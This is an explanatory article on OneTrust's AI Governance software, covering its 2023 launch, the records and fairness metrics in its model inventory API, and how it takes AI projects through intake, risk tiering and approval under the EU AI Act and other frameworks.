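# OneTrust AI Governance: its 2023 launch, model inventory and risk assessments

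## The 2023 launch and the privacy business behind it

OneTrust AI Governance is software that companies use to keep a list of the AI systems they build or buy, assess the risks of each and record who approved it. As a general term, AI governance means deciding what an organisation may use AI for and who is responsible for it. OneTrust, a private company in Atlanta whose older business is software for complying with privacy law, announced the product in May 2023 and opened it to all customers that autumn. Almost everything public about the launch comes from the company, either directly or through trade sites that reprinted its announcements. These sources are good evidence of what OneTrust promised and when, but much weaker evidence of how the software worked for customers.

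Kabir Barday founded OneTrust in 2016, two years before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. The regulation requires organisations to know what personal data they hold and to justify what they do with it. OneTrust (2021) traced its start to the many companies that could no longer manage this by hand. In September 2016, OneTrust and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) launched an online platform for privacy assessments, free to IAPP members (OneTrust, 2016). OneTrust later explained and promoted its 2023 AI product through the IAPP.

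In 2020 Inc. magazine ranked OneTrust first among the fastest-growing private companies in America. Its revenue grew 48,337% from 2016 to 2019, according to Magzter's *Kabir Barday*, a copy of Inc.'s profile of the founder. The IAPP mistakenly reported this as annual growth. The profile gives revenue of more than $70 million for 2019, which implies only about $145,000 in 2016, so the percentage is high largely because the starting revenue was tiny. By its fifth birthday the company had 10,000 customers and a valuation of $5.3 billion. In June 2022 it cut about 950 jobs, a quarter of its staff, and SiliconANGLE's *OneTrust expands platform with real-time AI governance and agent oversight capabilities* (2026) puts its valuation at the 2023 funding round at $4.5 billion. But by September 2023 it had more than 14,000 privacy customers it could sell a new product to.

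### Privacy tools and engineering tools

What those customers had bought was largely a way of running assessments. A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a structured review of how a project handles personal data and what harm it could do to the people concerned. In practice it is usually a questionnaire that a project's owner fills in and a privacy officer reviews. The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the form that the GDPR makes mandatory. Article 35 requires one before an organisation starts any processing of personal data that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, particularly where it uses new technologies. The article names some cases that always qualify:

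- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, where the resulting decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

A lender that lets a model refuse loan applications falls under the first case. Its DPIA must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains after those measures, the lender must consult the regulator under Article 36 before going ahead.

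Assessments depend on knowing where the data is. A data map shows what personal data an organisation holds, where it came from, which systems and suppliers it passes through and which borders it crosses. OneTrust's *Products to Operationalize Privacy, Security, and Data Governance Programs* also includes "complete records of processing" in the map, the written records that Article 30 of the GDPR requires most organisations to keep. OneTrust (2016) was already advertising assessments and data mapping on a single platform in its first year. A year later, OneTrust (2017) added questionnaire templates for records of processing, a full DPIA and a PIA "pre-screen", a short form that comes before the fuller assessment. AI Governance similarly uses a brief intake questionnaire to determine how much review an AI project gets.

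Engineers keep their own records in MLOps (machine learning operations) tools, the software they use to train, version, deploy and monitor models. The model registry is the part that stores model versions and their details. When the lender's engineers retrain the loan model on last year's applications, the registry stores the new version, typically with a note of the training data and test scores, and keeps the old ones for comparison. The privacy office may see none of this. Its data map can show that applicants' income details go to the credit department without showing that a model was trained on them.

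AI Governance was meant to close that gap. Blake Brannon, then OneTrust's chief product and strategy officer, told IAPP staff writer Alex LaCasse how it works. According to LaCasse's article, *Trust intelligence vendor launches AI Governance solution*, the software connects to the MLOps tools and detects when an engineer creates a project or adds a dataset to an existing model. The customer can then approach the people involved and start assessing the risk.

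### From early access to general sale

Metro Atlanta CEO, a local business site, carried the first announcement on 18 May 2023 as *OneTrust Introduces AI Governance Solution to Inventory, Assess, and Monitor AI Risk*. At that point OneTrust offered the product only to "select, qualifying customers" through an early access programme, whose members would try it and give feedback to shape its development. On the sign-up page, *Join the AI Governance Early Access Program*, OneTrust promised them a better understanding of how AI regulation affected their organisations. LaCasse wrote while the programme was running that wider access was planned for the autumn and general availability for 2024.

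On 18 September, during its TrustWeek event, OneTrust (2023) announced new features across its platform, listing AI Governance first. *Embracing Responsible AI* (2023), a blog post published the same day by Riyaz Habibbhai, who ran product marketing at the company, described the product in more detail. OneTrust also issued a separate notice that AI Governance was "now available on the Trust Intelligence Platform", its full software suite. CIO Influence printed the notice as *OneTrust Delivers Visibility, Lifecycle Management, and Risk Mitigation for Enterprise AI*, and Help Net Security published nearly the same text as *OneTrust AI Governance helps organizations manage AI systems and mitigate risk*. The news aggregator Cyber Tzar (2023) logged the Help Net Security article at 11:00 UTC on 27 September, so OneTrust had issued the notice by then, possibly as early as TrustWeek. On 29 September,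 Help Net Security's *New infosec products of the week* (2023) included AI Governance.

OneTrust (2023) widened the offer on 2 November, announcing in a release timed for the IAPP's AI governance conference in Boston that the product was "now available to all organizations". It named BHG Financial and Vodafone as customers but did not describe how either company used the product. OneTrust also announced that it had become a "foundational supporter" of the IAPP's AI Governance Center, which may affect the IAPP's independence when it comments on the product. On 11 December, days after EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, OneTrust (2023) announced the "general availability" of a package for complying with the act.

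None of this fits the 2024 date that LaCasse gave. OneTrust may have moved faster than it planned, or it may have meant something narrower by general availability, a term that software vendors often keep for a finished release with full support. In the autumn it wrote only that AI Governance was "available". It used the longer phrase in December, to describe the AI Act package. A release of 12 February 2024 gives some support to the narrower meaning. In it, OneTrust (2024) presented as new several connections to outside machine-learning platforms that it had listed as existing features in November. It also announced risk assessments under four frameworks, all of which it had advertised in September. Probably any organisation could buy AI Governance from November 2023, but parts of it were not finished until early the next year.

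### The alerts that dropped out

OneTrust also changed how it described the product. In May, it pitched the product as a way to inventory, assess and monitor AI. By September, its headings were about understanding where AI is in use, governing the development lifecycle and mitigating risk.

| | May 2023 announcement | September 2023 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Projects, models and datasets, both in-house and third-party | Projects, models and datasets, with links to vendors and processing activities |
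| Link to MLOps tools | Detects the use of models and changes to them | Detects models automatically |
| Lifecycle | No stages named | Ideation, experimentation, production, archive |
| Risk | Assessment against laws and frameworks; automatic compliance documents | Assessment against laws, frameworks and company policy; automatic risk levels for bias, fairness and transparency |
| Alerts | Drift, bias, fairness, accuracy and quality | None mentioned |

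Much of this is a change of emphasis, but the loss of the alerts matters more because they were the one promised function that would have depended on continuing to evaluate the models themselves. OneTrust's *AI Model Drift* defines drift as a decline in a model's performance as data or surroundings change, and bias as systematic unfairness that comes from the training data. Software can look for both, but it needs a steady supply of data from the running system. According to Red Hat's *Overview of model monitoring*, a tool detects a shift in the data by comparing the latest real-world data with the training data. If the lender trained its model while interest rates were low, a rise in rates would change who applies for loans, and the tool could raise an alert once the new applications differed from the old ones by more than a set threshold. A bias check needs the model's decisions broken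 down by group, and an accuracy check needs records of which borrowers eventually repaid.

The risk levels in the September version came from a different source. Habibbhai explained that the software assigns them "based on respondent input", meaning the answers people give in a questionnaire. If the owner of the loan project answers that the team looked for unequal refusal rates and found none, the level reflects that answer, regardless of how good the test was. This is a reasonable way to decide which projects deserve a closer look, but it cannot reveal a fault that the respondent does not know about.

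The alerts are missing from OneTrust's own September texts as well as from the trade site's notice, which might have been trimmed. Neither the TrustWeek release nor Habibbhai's post mentions them, although Habibbhai lists model drift among the risks of AI. OneTrust's *Fall Release 2023* (2023) lists three functions for AI Governance, and monitoring is not one of them. The early access page listed only inventory, risk evaluation and compliance. OneTrust repeated the phrase "inventory, assess, and monitor" in the November release and again in April 2024, when it joined the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit. However, the feature list accompanying the November release included nothing that corresponded to the promised alerts.

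OneTrust probably released the inventory and the assessments first and left the drift alerts for later, since a vendor with working alerts would have good reason to advertise them at launch. Their omission from the marketing copy doesn't prove that the feature was absent, but SiliconANGLE's March 2026 report, which describes continuous monitoring as a new capability, is consistent with this explanation. The automatic drafting of conformity assessments, the checks that the AI Act requires before a high-risk system goes on the market, also disappeared from the marketing copy between May and September. That omission is easier to understand, since the Act was still under negotiation.

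### Brannon's case for AI as a data problem

An inventory with questionnaires attached is close to what OneTrust already sold for privacy. Brannon argued that this was the right starting point, telling LaCasse that AI "is just another use of the same underlying data" and that governing it is "still kind of a data governance problem".

Data governance covers more than privacy, which strengthens the claim. Computer Weekly's *OneTrust defines information mandate to govern data & AI* quotes a definition that includes the availability, usability, integrity and security of an organisation's data. By that definition, a mislabelled or unbalanced training set is a governance failure even if it contains nothing about any identifiable person. Models learn their behaviour from data, so an organisation that controls the data has some control over how they behave. The purpose of a model also matters. Brannon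 suggested that most people would accept the use of health data to predict cancer, but that using the same data to predict what someone wants to eat, so that a company can target advertisements, would require consent. Privacy officers have been judging uses of data for years, and they already have law to apply. The GDPR binds any AI system that processes personal data, and Brannon described such laws as stand-ins until AI-specific ones arrived. A company with a working data map, named owners and an approval process can add models to its existing system, which is much easier than building a separate one.

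The argument is weakest when the harm comes from what a system does. An assistant could give a maintenance engineer the wrong pressure limit for a boiler, or a software agent could delete the wrong files, without using any personal data. Even if the training data was accurate and lawfully obtained, a language model can still produce false statements. A company that looked for AI risks only in its privacy records would miss both systems, because Article 35 would not require a DPIA and a map of personal data would not include them. OneTrust came close to conceding this in its own marketing. Habibbhai distinguished drift, fairness and transparency from the "known risks" of privacy, and the company advertised a December 2023 webinar on the "pitfalls of repurposing records of processing to manage AI systems".

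Brannon would reply that the product never relied on privacy rules alone. It also drew on frameworks written for AI, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, and it flagged uses that the AI Act was set to prohibit. The British toolkit is little help with the boiler, since it comes from a data protection regulator and covers data protection risks. NIST's framework is more useful because its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI include reliability and safety as well as privacy. An assessment that follows it should cover the risk of wrong pressure limits whether or not the assistant handles personal data.

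That answers the objection to the product better than the objection to the slogan, because a company needs the NIST framework for the questions that data governance leaves out. It also leaves the hard part to the customer, who has to find out how often the assistant gets the limit wrong before anyone can answer the question usefully. Brannon acknowledged that software would not take this over, telling LaCasse that AI governance "is contextual and requires human judgment".

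## What the inventory records about a model

The central inventory that OneTrust promised at the launch is a database of linked records. The company publishes documentation for its application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software create, read and change those records. The documentation is better evidence than the marketing copy because it lists the fields, the values they accept and the links between records. It does not show which fields customers fill in, or how carefully.

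### Record types and links

The older of two API descriptions, OneTrust's *Platform*, covers three types of AI record. A project is a proposed or running use of AI, with fields for its intended use, business value, owner, deadline and status. A model is the trained software that makes predictions or produces text. A dataset is a body of data for training or testing a model, and its fields include the kind of data, source, licence and version. In the lender's inventory, the project would be automatic approval of small loans, the model would be the loan model and the dataset would be last year's applications.

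Projects and models need separate records because one model can have several uses. The lender might also use its loan model to choose which existing customers to offer more credit. That use carries different risks, so it would have its own project, and both projects would link to the same model.

Each link has a label for each direction, so a project "references" a model and the model "is referenced in" the project. OneTrust's examples also link a model to its vendor and to a dataset, and customers can define other types of link. In the launch announcement, as printed by the trade site Datatechvibe, OneTrust promised that such relationships would "trace the path of data from its origin". If the lender discovers that last year's applications include data it had promised to delete, a reviewer can start at the dataset, follow the links to every model trained on it, and then find the projects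 that use those models and the people who own them. If a vendor reports a security breach, the reviewer can start at the vendor and follow the links in the same way.

Links to processing activities, the entries in a privacy data map, are harder to confirm. OneTrust advertised them in September 2023, but the older API description contains no example of one. A OneTrust overview diagram includes "PIA & Data Map" among the sources that feed the central inventory, so the privacy records probably connect to it in some way. This may be the most useful link for a privacy officer, since it could connect a model to the company's purpose for collecting the data.

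A reviewer can follow only the links that a person or a connected tool has created. If no link joins a dataset to a model, the model may never have used the data, or nobody may have recorded that it did.

OneTrust's newer description, *AI Governance*, adds AI systems and AI agents to the inventory. A system is the whole product that people use, such as a customer service chatbot that combines a language model with a search tool and a filter. An agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. OneTrust's example labels the link from a system to a model "is composed of". Adding systems brings the inventory closer to the AI Act, whose risk categories apply mainly to systems.

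### A sample record for an image classifier

The older documentation includes a detailed sample record from June 2025 to illustrate the command for creating a model. The record describes a version of MobileNet-v3, a small neural network that sorts photographs into categories.

| Field | Value in the sample |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.3.1 |
| Owner | A named user |
| Hosting provider | Amazon Web Services |
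| Task type | Image classification |
| Autonomy level | Human support |
| Internal or third party | Self-managed open source software |
| Generative AI | Yes |
| Programming language | R |
| Known biases | Possible cultural bias from the training data |
| Limitations | Needs a lot of computing power; may be slow in real-time use |
| Stage | Ideation |

The record also contains four fairness figures and a link to the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Its free-text fields for biases and limitations resemble parts of a model card, a short document in which developers describe a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits.

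Some of the fields help a reviewer work out who is responsible. The owner is the person to ask. The origin field shows that the company runs a freely available model itself, so there may be no vendor contractually obliged to fix it. The autonomy level describes how far the model acts without a person. "Human support" presumably means that the model assists someone who makes the decision, though OneTrust does not define the term there.

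"Ideation" is the first stage of the default workflow. The sample request does not include a stage, so the software evidently assigned it. A model at version 2.3.1 with a hosting provider is unlikely to be just an idea, so the stage shows where the record is in the customer's process, which may lag well behind the model's development.

Of these fields, only the name is compulsory, according to the documentation. Customers can add their own fields and make those compulsory too. OneTrust's glossary entry *AI Model Inventory* recommends documenting a model's training data, risk tier and version history. The standard form for creating a model has a field for the current version only and none for the risk tier, and it shows training data through a link to a dataset, if someone has made one. Customers would therefore need to add some fields to follow OneTrust's own advice.

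### The four fairness figures

OneTrust's documentation lists the four figures without defining them. They are standard measures for models that make yes-or-no decisions about people, and each compares how a model treats different groups.

Demographic parity compares selection rates. For the lender, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the model approves, or P(approved | group). Equalized odds takes into account what the right decision would have been, and uses two rates for each group:

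- the true positive rate (TPR), P(approved | would repay, group);
- the false positive rate (FPR), P(approved | would default, group).

| Measure | Usual formula | Value if groups are equal | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | Highest selection rate − lowest selection rate | 0 | 0.05 |
| Demographic parity ratio | Lowest selection rate ÷ highest selection rate | 1 | 0.92 |
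| Equalized odds difference | The larger of (highest TPR − lowest TPR) and (highest FPR − lowest FPR) | 0 | 0.07 |
| Equalized odds ratio | The smaller of (lowest TPR ÷ highest TPR) and (lowest FPR ÷ highest FPR) | 1 | 0.89 |

Suppose the loan model approves 62.5% of applicants in one group and 57.5% in another. The difference is 0.625 − 0.575 = 0.05 and the ratio is 0.575 ÷ 0.625 = 0.92, which are the sample's parity figures. If those figures are exact, no other pair of rates fits them. If the higher rate is h, the lower rate is 0.92h and the difference is 0.08h, so 0.08h = 0.05 and h = 0.625.

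The ratio is useful when approvals are rare. Rates of 6% and 1% also differ by 0.05, but their ratio is only 0.17, because applicants in the first group are six times as likely to get a loan.

The two equalized odds figures can come from different rates. If the model approves 90% and 83% of the applicants in two groups who would repay, and 20% and 17.8% of those who would default, the difference of 0.07 comes from the applicants who would repay and the ratio of 0.89 from those who would default. Equalized odds can also conflict with demographic parity. If one group repays more often than the other, a model that predicted every repayment correctly would have an equalized odds difference of zero and still approve the groups at different rates. Someone at the lender has to decide which measure matters for loans.

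The standard form has no fields for the groups the lender compared, the number of people in them or the date of the test, which makes the figures hard to interpret. If each group had 40 applicants, the rates above would mean 25 approvals against 23, a gap that could easily be chance, whereas with 40,000 in each group the gap would be 2,000 people.

The sample call submits the four figures as finished values, just as it submits the model's name. The older API description includes no command for calculating the rates from a model's decisions. Customers can add a field calculated from other numerical fields, so the software could probably subtract one selection rate from another, but someone would first have to measure both.

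Other OneTrust material does not make clear whether another component does the calculation. The launch text in Metro Atlanta CEO said that "teams" could evaluate models for bias and fairness, without specifying whose software would do this. A later OneTrust blog post, *Why an AI Inventory Is the Foundation of AI Governance*, refers to "capturing" evaluation metrics, which sounds more like collecting results than producing them. The figures most likely come from the customer's engineers or their MLOps tools.

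### Complete records that are wrong

The sample has a value for every field in the table above, but at least one of them is false. Its generative AI field is set to "Yes", although generative AI produces new text, images or sound and this classifier only labels existing pictures. One of OneTrust's example searches filters the inventory for generative models, and a similar search would return this classifier. The opposite mistake would be worse, because any review that began with that filter would miss a text generator marked "No".

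Other entries look doubtful too. The record gives the programming language as R, but the model's full name begins with "timm", which is a Python library. It lists heavy computing needs as a limitation, which is odd because engineers designed the MobileNet family to run on phones. The fairness figures have no obvious meaning, because sorting photographs into categories does not select or reject anyone.

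The request and the response also differ in the known biases field, which contains "May have cultural bias based on training data" in the request but only the word "text" in the response. Another of OneTrust's example searches, for models whose biases mention "cultural", would match the record as submitted but not as returned.

A second sample, for an audio compression model called Mimi, lists a parity difference of 0.9 and a parity ratio of 0.8, which cannot both be correct. By the same algebra as before, 0.2h = 0.9, so the model would have to select 450% of one group. The sample response returns both numbers unchanged, and the documentation describes no check that would reject them.

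These are probably placeholders that someone typed while testing the software, so they don't indicate how often customers' records are wrong. But they show that a reviewer should not assume that a full record is accurate. OneTrust's documentation suggests searching for models with a demographic parity ratio of at least 0.9 and an equalized odds ratio of at least 0.85, and the image classifier would meet both thresholds.

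### Two generations of the API

The older API handles models as objects in the Object Manager, a general-purpose tool where customers can also define record types unrelated to AI. Even the project record is not specific to AI, since a project can also be a marketing campaign, business process or product. The newer API belongs to a dedicated AI Governance service. OneTrust's reference page *Get List of Entity Types* lists models, datasets, AI systems and AI agents as the records this API supports. OneTrust planned to move customers to the service "over the course of the Spring". It gave no year, but its sample data runs to February 2026, which suggests spring 2026.

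The change suggests that OneTrust first built the AI inventory by adding ready-made record types to an existing tool, and later gave it its own service. This is an inference from labels in the documentation, which does not describe how OneTrust built the product. Model records in the new service belong to a module called "AIGovernance", but their internal labels still begin with "CE", apparently short for "custom entity", the older tool's name for its objects. The link type that joins a system to its components still belongs to the old module. In the older documentation, the sample project type dates from 3 February 2023, three months before the launch. Labels can stay the same after the code changes, however, so OneTrust may have rebuilt more than they suggest.

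If the inference is right, it helps explain how OneTrust went from early access to general sale in under six months. Customers could already attach tasks, documents, comments, risks and controls to a record in the Object Manager, and AI projects could use all of these from the start. It may also explain the 450% selection rate, because a general-purpose tool would not necessarily be built to handle parity ratios.

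Projects are missing from the new service's list of supported records, although OneTrust still describes them as part of the inventory. They probably remain in the Object Manager because other OneTrust products also use them.

### AI that nobody listed

An inventory can be accurate in every field and still leave out much of the AI that a company uses. OneTrust acknowledges on its product page *AI Discovery and Registry* that formal intake misses AI embedded in bought software, agents that teams build internally, and "shadow AI", the tools that staff adopt without approval. For example, the lender's personnel department might have bought recruitment software years ago. If the vendor later adds a feature that ranks job applicants, the department may start using it without filling in an intake form, since it has not bought anything new.

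OneTrust uses a process called discovery to find AI that nobody has declared and send it for review. Part of this process is automatic, using connections to other software that can report models and agents on the platforms they reach. The rest consists of vendor reviews, periodic checks and attestations, in which the owner of a business system confirms what AI it contains. OneTrust also recommends comparing several sources, including purchasing records and the use of outside APIs. This is sensible because an invoice from an AI provider can reveal a tool that its users never mentioned. Attestations have the same weakness as questionnaires, since the head of personnel cannot declare a ranking feature she has not noticed.

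In its blog post on AI inventories, OneTrust seems to accept that weakness. It argues for a move from "attestation-based governance to signal-based governance", which would rely on audit logs, data access and other traces of running systems. But a company can collect signals only from systems it can observe. An employee who types a customer's details into a chatbot on a personal phone may leave no trace in the company's logs or purchasing records. The discovery page gives no figures on how much undeclared AI the process finds, so a buyer cannot judge from it how much the process would miss.

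OneTrust announced two further additions to the inventory on 18 November 2026, in a press release published by IT Business Net as *OneTrust’s Fall ’26 Release Brings Continuous Governance into Enterprise Workflows* (2026). The first is a library of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many companies build on. It provides information about each model's provider, suggests matches with models in the customer's inventory and shows which models are being retired by their providers. This could prevent some of the errors in the MobileNet sample, since customers would no longer have to research and enter the same facts separately. The library cannot provide facts about the customer's own use of a model, such as the approval rates of different groups.

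The second addition is a lineage view, an interactive diagram of the relationships among AI systems, models, agents, projects, risks, controls and workflows. If a provider retired the language model behind the lender's chatbot, the diagram could show which other systems and agents also used that model. The diagram presumably draws on the links already in the inventory, so a system that nobody had linked to the model would be missing and could stop working without warning.

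## From intake form to approval: how a project is assessed

OneTrust's marketing pages, slides and API documentation describe how a proposed use of AI gets from an intake form to approval. An invented project at the lender illustrates the steps. The lender receives thousands of applications for branch jobs each year, and its head of personnel wants a model that ranks the applicants so that recruiters can read the most promising applications first. Engineers would train the model on the lender's past hiring decisions.

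### The intake form

The head of personnel begins with an intake form. According to OneTrust's *AI Governance Workflows Built for Audit Readiness*, the form has a separate field for each of seven facts about the project.

| Intake field | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of personnel |
| Intended use | Rank applicants for branch jobs |
| Data inputs | CVs, application forms, five years of hiring decisions |
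| Output type | A score for each applicant |
| Human oversight | A recruiter decides whom to interview |
| Third-party dependencies | An outside language model that extracts facts from CVs |
| Regulatory exposure | GDPR and AI Act |

OneTrust's *AI project intake workflow checklist* adds the intended users, security requirements, business value and investment. OneTrust's 2025 slides, *Accelerating innovation with AI-ready governance*, also separate the data that trains a model from the data that people later feed into it. This distinction matters for the hiring project because the model learns what to look for from old hiring decisions, not from the new CVs it processes. If recruiters used to favour graduates of two local universities, the model would probably learn to do the same.

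According to the description of a September 2025 IAPP conference session, *What is the “Perfect” AI Use Case Intake Process?*, a long intake form can produce confused answers and discourage teams from starting, while a short one can miss important context.

Discovery tools may find a model that nobody declared, but only the head of personnel can explain what she wants it for, and she does so by filling in a form. That makes it hard to accept OneTrust's claim that its intake involves "no reliance on individual teams to self-report".

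### From answers to a risk tier

Submitting the form adds the project to the inventory and starts reviews based on the answers. In OneTrust's examples, personal data triggers a DPIA, a third-party model triggers vendor tracking, and a customer-facing use triggers a more demanding assessment. The hiring project would trigger the first two. Job applicants are not customers, so the lender would need its own rule to send recruitment projects to the more demanding assessment.

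Customers have been able to write such rules without a developer's help since early 2024. Help Net Security's *OneTrust platform enhancements accelerate AI adoption* describes "automation rules" that flag a risk or start an action when a record meets a condition, such as having a certain attribute or reaching a certain workflow stage. The lender could write a rule that puts any project with the purpose "recruitment" in the high tier and assigns it to an employment lawyer.

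The tier determines how much work follows. The OneTrust slides set out these requirements:

| Tier | What the project needs |
|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, transparency and monitoring, on a fast track |
| Medium | The same, plus a formal acceptance of the risk |
| High | The same as medium, plus enhanced due diligence and review by an executive committee |
| Unacceptable | Nothing further: the company rejects it |

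Laurence McNally, who managed the product, explained in *Understanding the EU AI Act's Risk Levels* (2023) that AI Governance could automatically reject uses that the Act would ban and automatically approve those with limited or minimal risk, leaving high-risk uses to people. In McNally's example, a marketing team wants to write personalised emails with OpenAI's GPT-4, and the tool rates the project low-risk and approves it.

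That example shows the danger of relying on one scale. Personalised emails normally use customers' personal data, and a low risk level under the AI Act does not determine whether the GDPR allows that use. The newer workflow handles this better because any use of personal data triggers a DPIA, regardless of the AI Act level.

OneTrust's 2026 data sheet advertises automated tiering and "dynamic risk scoring" but gives no formula for turning answers into a score. A template from a rival privacy vendor, TrustArc's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), shows one simple method. To measure how effective a company's safeguards are, most of its scored questions give 4 points for "yes" and 0 for "no". The lender would therefore get 4 points for answering "yes" to the question about bias in training data, however weak its measures are.

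A total score from a form like TrustArc's is too crude to measure risk. One of its scales seems to run the wrong way. It gives 2 to a system with a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person takes part in each decision, and 3 to one with a "human on the loop", who supervises and can step in. OneTrust recommends a human in the loop for high-impact steps, so a lender that followed its advice and had a recruiter make every decision would score lower on TrustArc's form than one that only supervised the model. The form also has two nearly identical questions about whether data is traceable, so adding up the scores would count the same safeguard twice.

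### The hiring model under the AI Act

OneTrust's AI Act classification should put the hiring model in the high-risk group. McNally, writing about the draft Act, listed résumé sorting there because it can affect a person's career. The final Act has the same result because its Annex III includes recruitment. OneTrust's *AI Act High-risk Systems* explains that the classification depends on the use and its context, whatever the underlying technique. A small model that ranks applicants is therefore high-risk even though a much larger spam filter is not. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose little risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, as the hiring model does when it scores applicants from their CVs.

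The lender's duties also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into use under its own name, while a deployer uses one. The lender would be both. If it bought a finished ranking tool, it would normally be only a deployer, but it could become a provider by modifying the tool substantially. TrustArc's template includes a question to check for this.

OneTrust's AI Act package, released in December 2023, included classification, an inventory, policy management, checks on training data and help producing model cards. In the announcement, OneTrust described the Act as covering the automated processing of personal data, which is the GDPR's scope. The AI Act also covers systems that use no personal data. In February 2024, OneTrust announced that customers could classify a project by AI Act risk level in the intake assessment, while the project was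 still an idea.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to Annex III uses such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The delay does not affect the GDPR, so the lender would probably still need a DPIA before using its hiring model.

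### The frameworks behind the questions

Besides the Act, OneTrust's assessments draw on several voluntary frameworks. The questions in this table illustrate what each framework could add to the review of the hiring model. They are not quoted from OneTrust's templates.

| Framework | What it is | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | US guidance with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage | Whom could the ranking harm, and how will the lender measure it? |
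| EU AI Act | Law with duties that depend on use and role | Is the lender a provider, a deployer or both? |
| ISO 42001 | International standard for managing AI across an organisation, open to certification | Who is responsible for reviewing the model each year? |
| OECD classification framework | A way to describe a system by the people it affects, its economic context, data, model and task | Can applicants opt out of the ranking? |
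| ALTAI (Assessment List for Trustworthy AI) | A self-assessment checklist from an EU expert group | Can recruiters overrule the ranking? |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office toolkit | A guide to AI risks under data protection law | Does the model need everything in the CV? |

In February 2024 OneTrust advertised assessments under the NIST, OECD, ALTAI and British frameworks. Its 2026 data sheet lists templates for the AI Act, NIST and ISO 42001, a standard published only in December 2023. OneTrust may still offer the others, but it now promotes templates for a law and a certifiable standard, which give customers something definite to show a regulator or auditor.

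OneTrust's explanations of these rules contain mistakes. Its workflow page cites Article 61 for the AI Act's requirement for monitoring after sale, but that was the draft's numbering, and the requirement is in Article 72 of the final Act. The page also describes NIST's "GOVERN 6" category as covering risk tolerance, when it concerns third-party software, data and supply chains. The templates may still match questions to the right rules, but the lender's lawyers should check this before giving an auditor a report sorted by framework.

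### Review, approval and what follows

The hiring project's high tier leads to a full assessment. According to the API documentation in OneTrust's *Privacy Automation*, the software creates a questionnaire from a template, assigns it to respondents and can fill in details from the inventory. Respondents must answer every required question before submitting it. A reviewer can then send it back with comments, record a risk or complete the assessment by choosing from a list of results.

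Suppose a reviewer notices that the lender hired very few people over 50 in the five years covered by the training data. She records a risk that the model will rank older applicants too low. By default she can rate the risk low, medium, high or very high, although some customers use a heatmap, typically a grid of likelihood and severity. She names the head of personnel as the risk's owner, because the software requires an owner before she can send a recommendation. She recommends that the engineers compare rankings by age group before any recruiter sees them.

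High-risk projects can need approval from legal, privacy, security, compliance and business leaders. The software logs each decision with the reason, the time and the person accountable. *Establishing an AI Governance Committee* (Siudika and Evans, 2025) describes how OneTrust reviews its own projects. The company's executive committee meets every quarter, smaller groups review individual projects more often, and members can vote electronically between meetings. Personnel systems that process personal information get extra checks for bias and fairness. Siudika and Evans write that a human always reviews the company's assessments, even those it has partly automated. This is more cautious than the automatic approval that McNally described to customers.

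After approval, the software assigns controls, which are safeguards the lender has to keep in place. Each has an owner, a testing schedule and linked evidence. One control can satisfy several frameworks, so the lender would need to record only one time that a recruiter checks the lowest-ranked applications. If a control fails or someone misses a review, the software sends the problem to its owner with a deadline.

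The order of these steps is a weakness. As OneTrust describes it, the controls come after approval, so the committee could approve the hiring model before anyone has tested whether recruiters read the lowest-ranked applications. The lender can avoid this by first approving only a trial and requiring the test results before full use.

OneTrust's *Govern AI Risk* recommends reassessing the risk when a model, agent, dataset or pattern of use "materially changes". Retraining the hiring model on new decisions might qualify, and using it to choose branch managers almost certainly would. Unless the lender has written a rule for it, someone has to notice the change and decide that it is material. The software can copy the old answers into the new assessment, which saves time but makes it easy for a busy owner to resubmit answers that are no longer true.

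### What OneTrust added to its privacy assessments

Much of this process was familiar to OneTrust's privacy customers. OneTrust's undated page *Executing risk assessments* describes the privacy product, which offers more than 250 templates. The steps in that product closely match those for AI.

| Step | Privacy assessments | AI assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | A threshold form decides whether a PIA is necessary; high risk can lead to a DPIA | An intake form decides which assessments are necessary |
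| Scoring | Severity and likelihood of each risk | A tier for the project, then a level for each risk |
| Risk register | Risks flagged by software or reviewers | Risks flagged by software or reviewers, with named owners |
| Mitigation | Recommended remedies | Recommended remedies, plus controls with a testing schedule |
| Evidence | An exportable record of each project | A log of answers, approvals and control tests, sorted by framework if needed |

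The two products also share software. The API for "Privacy Automation" lists AI Governance as one of twelve types of assessment template, beside privacy impact assessments and vendor reviews. Some of its commands, including those for linking and reassigning assessments, list the older types but not AI Governance. OneTrust therefore probably added AI assessments to an existing engine and had not extended every function to them.

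OneTrust's own committee took a similar approach. Siudika and Evans describe using the company's third-party risk product and adding AI questions to existing risk and privacy assessments, such as whether anyone can explain a model's output and whether the data is adequate. They were writing in October 2025, two years after AI Governance went on sale, so a company can evidently do much of the work with older tools.

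Competing privacy vendors could also add an AI questionnaire without much difficulty. On 14 November 2023, TrustArc (2023) announced an AI risk template based on the NIST framework, adding to its library of more than 66 ready-made assessments. It also announced new controls that could trigger approval workflows for AI risks.

The inventory records are a more substantial addition than the questionnaire. A PIA can describe the hiring project, but AI Governance also links the project to records for the model and its training data. In the newer API, moving one of these records to another lifecycle stage, such as "Remediating" in OneTrust's example, can trigger a rule. The lender could use such a rule to start a new assessment whenever its engineers send the hiring model back for repair.

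### What a questionnaire can catch

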